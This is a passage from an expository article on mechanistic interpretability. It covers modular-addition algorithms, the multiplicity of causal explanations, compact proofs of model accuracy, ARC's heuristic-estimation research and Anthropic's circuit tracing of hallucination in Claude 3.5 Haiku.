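The clock algorithm has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which attention makes easy. Zhong and colleagues also trained a network whose attention was the same for every input, so it could not be used for multiplication. This network found the midpoint between a and b instead. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so each answer has its own pair of opposite pizza slices. The score for an answer c is

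|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which shrinks as a and b get further apart on the circle. The second is the clock's score. Modulo 7 with k = 1, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, but the pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. If two numbers are directly opposite each other, like 1 and 7 on an ordinary clock face, their midpoint is the centre, where all the slices meet, so the algorithm cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with only one circle, it got 33% of questions right, compared with 91% with three.

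The two algorithms can be told apart by their scores. When only one circle was left in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for only about 75%. Other networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, or did not arrange the numbers in circles.

Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each frequency in the network makes some answers plausible, and only the right answer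 is plausible at every frequency.

Even the same algorithm can be spread over different numbers of units. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 units in the relevant layer to add modulo 31. By a measure based on the units' outgoing weights, standard training concentrated the algorithm in about 154 units. A modified training rule, which gave every unit an equally strong learning signal, spread it over about 254. The networks with the spread-out version were more robust to the deletion of units, but those with the concentrated version learned subtraction about twice as fast.

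We can still say what a particular network does. Zhong and colleagues had different networks and could find out which algorithm each one used.

### Thousands of explanations for four inputs

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that many explanations can fit the same network, which is a more serious problem. They trained a tiny network to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One recipe is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". These recipes have different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which one a network uses.

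The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit from the inputs to the output and tested each one with the rest of the network deleted. Of these circuits, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they then listed every way to interpret its units as logical steps, such as "A or B", that was consistent with the units' activations. They found 536 interpretations per circuit on average and 45,543 in total.

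They also worked in the other direction, starting from two recipes and changing units' activations to find groups of units that behaved like the recipes' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each recipe. Most of the explanations from the two searches contradicted one another.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

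XOR is an extreme case. It has only four possible inputs (0 or 1 for each of A and B, apart from some added noise), and four cases constrain an explanation only loosely. Nanda and colleagues' explanation had to fit 12,769 inputs. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four functions. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network they trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem goes away in large models should have to show why.

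### Matching any algorithm to any network

The second search relies on causal abstraction, a formal definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. It requires a mapping between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. If we change a variable in the algorithm and make the corresponding change inside the network, the two must still give the same output.

One simple algorithm for completing the sentence "Anna and Ben found a mango, and Ben gave it to" is to record whether the giver is the person named first or second, and then output the other name. To test whether a language model uses this algorithm, researchers find the part of its activations that seems to record the giver's position. They replace it with the same part from a sentence in which the first person is the giver. If the model uses the algorithm, its answer should change from "Anna" to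 "Ben". The share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The relevant part may be spread across several units, so researchers usually convert the activations into new coordinates, swap the values of some of them, and convert back. In most studies the conversion is linear, essentially a rotation of the old coordinates.

The definition doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any conversion is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under some fairly mild assumptions. The most important is that different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated conversion can work out from them whatever the algorithm needs, and then choose new activations that make the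 network give the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They used small neural networks as conversions and perfectly matched an algorithm like the one above to untrained language models with random weights, which could not do the task. The match therefore came mostly from the conversions. When they allowed only linear conversions, they got a nearly perfect match only for a model that had finished training and could do the task.

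### Narrowing the choice

One response is to allow only linear mappings, but these would miss information that some networks store non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that do this, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, though it reports that nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

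Linear mappings can also link directions in a network that have no causal connection to each other. In *Parasite Features* (2026), mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations did this in two-digit addition and in a test of grammatical agreement. A swap may also succeed through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Position* (2026) therefore asks interpretability researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, such as that a patch doesn't activate a dormant circuit.

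Another response is to prefer simple explanations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed criteria for doing so. Simplicity helps, but it may leave more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two equally small explanations that are mirror images of each other, so no rule that treats both sides alike can choose between them.

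Some of the disagreement may be only apparent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) groups all mappings that lead to the same interpretation into one class, which would shorten some of the long lists. This grouping would not reconcile explanations that attribute different algorithms to the network.

A better test is whether an explanation also accounts for the results of interventions that were not used to find it. For example, after training their network, He and colleagues changed the rule that each unit applies to its total. When the units squared the total or took its absolute value, the network still got every sum right. When the units cubed it or left it unchanged, accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers.

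The wave explanation accounts for this. If the wave in a unit's incoming weights is shifted by an angle φ, the wave in its outgoing weights is shifted by 2φ. Squaring also doubles the shift, because

cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2

so the two waves line up and every unit supports the right answer. Cubing produces shifts of φ and 3φ instead. These don't line up with 2φ, and the contributions of many units with different shifts cancel out. The ordinary rule works because it is half the total plus half its absolute value, and the absolute value behaves like a square. An explanation that had merely been fitted to the network's normal behaviour would have no reason to get this right.

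People who want explanations for practical purposes may not mind having several. Méloux and colleagues describe the view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. In an earlier dispute about swaps that may have used dormant pathways, defenders of the method replied in part that its explanations were still useful in this way. That answer is reasonable for someone who wants to change a network's behaviour under familiar conditions, but less reassuring for someone who wants to know what the network will do under new conditions, where explanations that agree on all the tests so far may disagree.

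### Many proofs of one theorem

Mathematicians accept that a theorem can have several proofs. For example, the formula for the sum of the first n positive integers can be proved by induction or by pairing terms. Similarly, the clock and pizza algorithms are both correct ways to add modulo 113.

Explaining a network, though, requires saying which method it uses. This is more like asking which proof a student used in an exam. A teacher can't tell from the result alone, but can tell induction from pairing if the student shows the working, even if two teachers would divide that working into steps differently. Researchers can see all of a network's working, but it is unlabeled, and Méloux and colleagues' results show how many ways there can be to label it.

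Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single underlying explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject this view, but replies that anyone who holds it still needs evidence that picks out one explanation. When two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, an experiment can show that at least one is wrong. Some pairs of theories in physics can't be tested against each other this way. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network predicted the same result for every possible intervention, it is not clear what it would mean for only one of them to be true.

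## Proving what a network does from an explanation of how it works

Nanda and colleagues proved that the cosine algorithm adds correctly, but they had to measure how closely their network followed it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues worked out how a trained network does its task, then used that explanation to prove that the network itself is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs, without trying them all.

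### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had a single layer of attention and started from different random weights. On average, the networks got 99.92% of inputs right.

The networks all use much the same method. Attention sets how much each of the four numbers contributes to the output, and a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the input is 10, 50, 47, 20, then 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as 47, and vastly more than 10 or 20. The network then copies whatever it attends to, so it outputs 50. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

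The simplest proof does not use this explanation. A computer can run the network on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the right answers. Counting this way is exact but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. If each input had ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than 10¹⁸ inputs, far too many to try.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention blends the contributions of the numbers. The network roughly treats 10, 50, 47, 20 as a mixture of simpler inputs such as 10, 50, 10, 20 and 47, 50, 47, 20. If the network picks 50 for all the simpler inputs, it must also pick 50 for the mixture. So the proof only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which has a special role in this kind of network) and one other. This takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than trying every input. The proof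 guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%, averaged over the 151 networks. This is lower than the true accuracy partly because the proof assumes the worst possible order of the numbers.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because each proof includes a general argument that its calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. A wrong explanation only makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. This could help with the problem that Méloux and colleagues raised, that many explanations fit the same network, because researchers can compare explanations by the strength of the guarantee and the length of the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade causal explanations found by any other method, and cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and others (2024) and Jaburi and others (2025).

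### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of proving accuracy. Besides the two above, they tried 100 that give even shorter proofs, which never go through all combinations of three numbers.

| What the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Three different numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two at a time, with averaging | 2 million | 70.2% |
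| Two at a time, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shortest proofs save work by finding the worst case for each part of the network separately and adding these up, which can make the result too pessimistic. Suppose the right answer's lead over its rivals is the sum of two parts, and both depend on a number y that is either 1 or 2. The first part is 0 when y is 1 and 10 when y is 2. The second is within 1 of 10 when y is 1 and within 1 of 0 when y is 2, depending on another number. The lead is therefore never below 9. But the first part can be as low as 0 and the second as low as −1, so adding the separate worst cases gives −1, and the proof can't rule out a wrong answer. Averaging makes the result less pessimistic.

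Moving the second part's averages, 10 and 0, to the first part makes the first part always 10. What remains of the second part is never below −1, so the lower bound on the total is again 9. This helps only if the second part depends much more on y than on the other number, and we have to study the network to learn whether it does.

Gross and colleagues found other signs that short proofs require understanding the network. They counted the unexplained quantities in each proof, and the count fell from about a billion for the longest proof to a few thousand for the shortest. Many of the short proofs also rely on the assumption that the attention a number receives depends only on its size. The more accurate this assumption was for a network, the stronger the guarantee tended to be, even among proofs of the same length. The researchers could do little, however, to shorten the part of the proof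 that covers copying the number. They knew that the networks copy it but not how the weights do so.

Gross and colleagues could shorten their proofs only by using facts about how the networks work, so length is a better guide to understanding here than it was for the four-colour theorem. They admit, though, that the proofs gave them no new kind of insight. They had already found the explanation with ordinary interpretability methods.

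### Small errors that add up

A proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation ignores 10,000 small effects, each of which raises or lowers the right answer's lead by 0.01. If the effects are independent, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1. If they all push the same way, the total is 100. If the right answer leads by 10 before these effects are counted, the network is almost certainly correct when they are independent, but a proof must show that they don't combine to erase the lead.

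Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer. The network's attention comes from multiplying several matrices (tables of weights), and a simple approximation of the product is very accurate. But when they approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices in full avoids this but makes the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better explanations won't be enough to extend the method to large networks.

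### A proof that relies on the wrong features

Most formal verification of neural networks doesn't start from an explanation of what the network has learned. A common aim is to prove local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a given one. A program called a verifier tracks the whole range of possible values through the network, layer by layer.

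These ranges are often too wide. If two units both output the same number x, between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0. A verifier that keeps only the range of each unit can show only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. Such verifiers never certify a false claim but may fail to certify a true one. Other verifiers can in theory settle every case for networks that replace negative totals with zero, but the time they need grows exponentially in the worst case.

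Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, asked what such proofs rely on. They used networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. The verifier computes a range of possible values for each unit in the layer just before the output. They removed as many of these units as they could while the proof still worked, then made pictures of what the remaining units respond to.

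The proofs for ordinary networks relied on spurious features, which are unrelated to what the image shows. Training on images altered to fool the network removed some of these features. Training the network to be easy to verify removed all of them, but also removed some meaningful features. Combining the two kinds of training gave the best results.

A verifier might thus prove that a network still classifies a picture of a 7 as a "7" after small changes because of a few specks in one corner. The proof would be valid, but it would give no reason to expect the network to recognise a 7 without the specks. Banerjee and colleagues' evidence is less certain than the proofs they studied, since people have to judge from pictures which features are meaningful. The network may also use units that the proof doesn't need.

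Gross and colleagues' guarantees cover every possible input, which rules out this kind of luck. But the researchers could state exactly what the right answer is for every input, which nobody can do for photographs.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested handling errors that add up by estimating what typically happens instead of proving what happens in the worst case. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, which funded their project and has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the underlying principle. If we know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are related, we should treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen, until somebody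 points out a connection.

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A large number n has a chance of about 1/ln n of being prime. If n being prime and n + 2 being prime were independent events, the chance of both would be about 1/(ln n)². Adding this up for every n from 2 to a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

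The two events are not quite independent. A prime above 2 is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 12,500. But if n is a prime above 3, then n + 2 is divisible by 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. For divisibility by 5 the factor is 15/16, and for larger primes it gets closer and closer to 1. With all these corrections the estimate is about 8,250, and the true number of pairs is 8,169.

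The same reasoning fails for pairs of primes that differ by 1. It again predicts about 6,250 pairs below a million, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues accept that any heuristic argument can be overturned like this. But heuristic arguments are much easier to find than proofs, because they use only the connections that people have noticed, while a proof has to rule out every possible connection.

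In "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence", Christiano, Neyman and Xu say they would like a program that takes a claim and any number of arguments and always returns a best guess. Lean's kernel, in contrast, accepts a claim only with a complete proof. They list six properties the program should have, one of which is that irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates, but they knew of no program with all six. They do not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. For example, an estimate of how many twin primes there are gets worse if the only argument added is that n + 2 is odd whenever n is an odd prime.

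### A reason for every coincidence

For heuristic arguments to replace proofs, there must be one for every surprising thing a network does. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that any apparently outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, for instance, mathematicians would expect to find out why. Eric Neyman turned this principle into a precise conjecture about circuits in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

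The circuits take 3n bits (zeros and ones) as input and output 3n bits. They are reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

When n = 10, the strings have 30 bits. An input that ends in 10 zeros has 20 other bits that can vary, so there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) such inputs. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each output has a 1 in 2¹⁰ (1,024) chance of ending in 10 zeros, so we expect about 1,024 of the outputs to do so. In general, there are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and we expect about 2ⁿ of their outputs to end in n zeros. The chance that none do is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

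Some circuits do have the property. A circuit that flips every bit turns ten zeros at the end into ten ones, and this simple description explains why it never produces the zeros. Neyman conjectures that there is something to point out in every such case. More exactly, he conjectures that there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice and meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit with the property, there is some short advice that makes the program accept.
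2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice exists.

"Efficient" and "short" mean that the running time and the length of the advice grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

The second condition allows the program to accept some circuits that lack the property, which a proof checker must never do. Neyman explains why this is necessary with a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. Only the 2ⁿ settings of the middle bits now matter, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing the zeros. We expect one such output on average, and the chance of none is about 37%. When a circuit of this kind has the property, it has it by luck, and the only reason we can give is that it leaves the first n bits alone. The program must therefore accept that reason, even though most such circuits lack the property.

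If the program had to be right about all circuits instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This means roughly that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most experts think NP = coNP is false.

### What would refute it

One inexplicable circuit would not refute the conjecture, because somebody could write a program that recognises that circuit. A refutation would have to show that every efficient program fails, either by rejecting some circuit with the property whatever the advice, or by accepting more than 1% of random circuits when given suitable advice for each. Neyman has pointed out that one could in principle prove that each program wrongly rejects some circuit without producing the circuit.

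The conjecture could also be true but uninteresting. Neyman's first version was about circuits that output 1 for every input. A program can check that by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without advice or reasons. Sampling doesn't work so easily for the new version, because a circuit might produce the zeros for only a few inputs out of an enormous number. The new version also depends on random reversible circuits almost never having the property. Hilton, also of the Center, said that if this were wrong, they would have to abandon the conjecture.

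There is little direct evidence on the conjecture so far. Neyman reports that small circuits with the property had very obvious structure in the Center's experiments, but small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to find. He also suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. The best outcome might then be a specific program that seems to work and that nobody can find a counterexample to.

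Others are doubtful. A set of personal notes called *refuting NCP* says the principle should hold for many compressible systems, for "dumb reasons", but not in general. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Under that assumption, sceptics could refute the original conjecture by refuting any of the stronger versions.

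The Center cares about circuits because it hopes the same is true of neural networks. A trained network makes far fewer errors than a random one, and the Center wants to find the structure responsible. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed a version for networks with random weights. Their version needs networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, and they showed that very wide networks meet this requirement if the rule each unit applies has an average output of zero. The common rule of replacing negative totals with zero doesn't satisfy this condition, and networks that use it give more similar outputs for different inputs as they get deeper.

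In their version, a network takes in n numbers and outputs n numbers, and the coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s makes all n output numbers negative. As stated, this doesn't seem rare enough. Each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making them all negative, so we expect one such input on average, and about 37% of random networks should have none. Looking at only half of the output numbers should make the property rare.

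Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They write that if such conjectures are false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. Neyman says a refutation might lead the Center to change its research direction.

### Competing with random tests

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more practical goal, which it explains in *Competing with sampling*. The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on random inputs and count. The Center conjectures that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, one can always do at least as well by reasoning from that structure, with the same amount of computing. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

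Sampling and what the Center calls mechanistic estimates can give different answers from the same evidence. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimate is based on the observed outputs for those 100 inputs and an average of 0 for all the others, until there is a reason to change that guess.

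The Center hopes to use this method for disasters too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 1 in 10¹⁸, so estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply the estimates.

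In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to MLPs (plain networks without attention) with random weights. Suppose a unit's total follows a standard bell curve around 0. If the unit replaces negative totals with 0, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If a unit in the next layer gives weights of 0.5 and −0.3 to two such units, its average total can be calculated without running the network as 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.08. Calculating that unit's average output also requires knowing how much its total varies, which depends on how the two units are correlated. The paper's algorithm therefore passes averages, correlations and more complicated relationships among units from layer to layer, ignoring relationships above a chosen level of complexity.

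For networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed number of layers, a version of the algorithm beats sampling if the network is wide enough and the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers units that apply a polynomial, though the algorithm also worked with more common functions.

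The algorithm did especially well on rare events, estimating probabilities such as 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. With enough computing power for 5,695 samples, sampling would almost certainly miss an event that rare.

### Networks that have learned something

Random weights are the easy case, because the presumption of independence is nearly right for them. Training introduces connections between weights, which an explanation has to describe. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks released in January 2026, shows how hard this is. The largest network the Center thinks it more or less understands has 32 parameters. The Center's researchers put a lot of work into a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, but they could not fully explain it.

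Surprise accounting is an unusually strict standard for full understanding of a network. The smallest network analysed has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. The explanation of why it is nearly always right uses whether each parameter is positive or negative and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size. Each of these facts has two possible values, so it counts as one bit of surprise, which makes 14 bits. Four more comparisons add 4 bits. Two pairs of quantities must also agree to within about 1 part in 2,048, or 2¹¹, which adds 11 bits for each pair. Together, these 40 bits are enough to deduce an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one.

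By this standard, an explanation is complete if its surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. The researchers think a surprise of 40 bits plausibly meets it. Checking cases one by one worked for the smallest network, but in deeper networks the number of cases grows exponentially, and so does the surprise. The complaint about the four-colour proof was that a long list of separate checks leaves too much unexplained, and surprise is a way to measure how much.

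Matching sampling is an easier goal than full understanding, but the Center would still consider it a major breakthrough for the network with 432 parameters. Large language models have billions. In 2026 the Center also started a public contest to improve its algorithms, but the contest covers networks with random weights.

### Explanations that nobody reads

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center acknowledges other weaknesses in the Center's research. The Center has no clear definition of "mechanistic", although its main principle depends on the word. It also has no non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to describe a network's structure and use that description in an estimate. Winer writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

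A more basic objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be disguised so well that nobody could learn anything useful from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were disguised like this, studying them would be hopeless. The Center proposes to watch the training, record each piece of structure as it appears, and use that history to explain how the network works, but so far this is only a plan.

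Even if the plan succeeds, the explanations may not help people understand anything. The Center expects them to be in a formal language, and possibly as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would use them to estimate, for example, how often a network causes a catastrophe. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, many would be too long and too obscure to count as explanations.

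These estimates might still be useful for the kind of repair that critics think is impossible without understanding the mechanism. Wu and colleagues hope to train networks directly on estimates of rare failures, so that a network learns to avoid a disaster that never occurred in testing. An algorithm would then use the mechanism to correct the network, without any person needing to understand it. In a first experiment, they used only their estimates to train a small network to imitate one with random weights. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights and become less reliable as the network learns.

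## Why Claude invents facts: a mechanism found inside the model

Attempts to fully explain even a network with 432 parameters have fallen short, so people who study large language models usually try to explain part of a single behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this for hallucination in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, comes to answer a question or decline it.

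Haiku readily makes up facts when it is only continuing a text. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". It had no information about a sportsman of that name, but a sport usually comes next in such a sentence. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and declined to answer, because developers train chat models to do so when they lack the information. The team therefore looked for the parts of the model that prevent invented answers, and then looked at what happens when those parts fail.

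### A copy that people can read

Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because each one typically responds to many unrelated things. So the team trained a replacement model, a partial copy of Haiku with 30 million features that are easier to label. The copy keeps Haiku's attention, which moves information between words, but replaces the small networks that process the information at each word with features. The team trained these features to reproduce those networks' outputs with only a few active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it.

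The copy is not exact. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested copies of a smaller, 18-layer model. The best copy chose the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts, in a test that left out the easiest ones. The paper gives no such figure for Haiku.

To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the copy's values differ from the original's, and they make the copy use the original's attention pattern. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. But nobody can interpret the corrections, and a model can match another's output without sharing its mechanism, as the many explanations of the XOR network showed.

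With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect = activation of the first feature × weight of the connection

A feature adds up the effects on it and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows between the words of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the graph's points and about a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounts for. Researchers then group related features by hand. The simplified graph is a hypothesis about Haiku, which they test by changing the features' values in Haiku itself.

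### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

The team compared what happened when a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays and which sport Michael Jordan plays. The graphs suggested the following steps:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. This happens with any question, so Haiku declines by default.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
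3. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features for that person, which in turn activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" features.
4. Meanwhile, the word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport. They determine the answer only if the "can't answer" features are weak enough.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the "can't answer" features become active when their total input is at least 1. They receive 4 from the chat format and 2 from the "unknown name" features. For Batkin the total is 6, so Haiku declines to answer. For Jordan, the known-name features remove the 2 and contribute −5, so the total is −1 and Haiku answers "Basketball".

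Tests on Haiku itself mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the known-name features in the question about Batkin, Haiku stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with a word like "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal values to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

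### A familiar name and a missing fact

Haiku also invented an answer without interference. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined when the user asked for a paper by Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher.

Batson's name activated none of the known-name features the team had identified. Karpathy's name activated several, though more weakly than Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku declined. In the invented example, Karpathy's name might remove the 2 and contribute −3.5. The total would be 0.5, just too low for Haiku to decline. Without the −3.5, the total would be 4 and Haiku would decline.

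This is a causal explanation of why Haiku answered at all. The name was familiar enough to turn off the default, although the fact was missing. Once Haiku was going to answer, a famous paper from Karpathy's field was a plausible guess. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such errors as cases where Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That description is too strong here, since the guess depended on information about Karpathy's field. The circuit seems to rely too much on familiarity with a person, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has a particular fact about them.

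### How far the explanation reaches

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they warn that even these capture only a small fraction of what happens inside Haiku. Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. The graphs show what information attention moved from one word to another, but not why. Haiku is also more than two years old, and the researchers expected that more advanced models might track what they know in more sophisticated ways.

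Other groups have since rebuilt the method for small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. In a joint review on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode report that this work reproduced many of the original findings. One weakness they describe is that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. The wave structure that others have found in language models' arithmetic disappears in the graphs, and addition looks like a set of lookup tables.

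The known-name circuit also had a precedent. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted something as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They found some features that were active almost only for known things and others that were active almost only for unknown ones. For example, one feature was active for the real film "12 Angry Men", and another for "20 Angry Men", which doesn't exist.

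Adding the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing it from the weights made the model decline much less often. Adding the known-name feature made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. Ferrando and colleagues found these features in a version of Gemma without chat training, but they also affected the chat version. This suggests that chat training used a mechanism the model already had.

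### Strong pushes and normal values

A feature that can force a behaviour may normally play little part in it. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (October 2026), Che and Li retested the features from Gemma 2 2B. The earlier experiment had added a change about twice as large as the whole activation it modified. Che and Li instead copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one.

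Suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unknown names and 20% of questions about known names, a difference of 40 points. If the copied value raises the 20% to 24%, the feature alone reproduces a tenth of the difference. The share was also small in the real experiment, and the model declined much more often only when Che and Li pushed the feature beyond its natural range.

Their test can detect larger effects, as it did for a set of features that help a small model choose between "is" and "are". They also tried a broader measure of familiarity, the average difference between a model's activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, setting this measure to its value for unknown names had a strong effect, but setting it to its value for known names had a weak one. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. One possible reason for a weak effect is that several parts of a model carry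 the same information, so changing one makes little difference.

Che and Li did not test Haiku. Haiku's graphs also contain evidence about connections between features at their normal values, but the graphs describe the copy, and the tests on Haiku itself used strong pushes. Those tests show that the known-name features can control whether Haiku answers, but they don't show how much of Haiku's normal behaviour depends on them.

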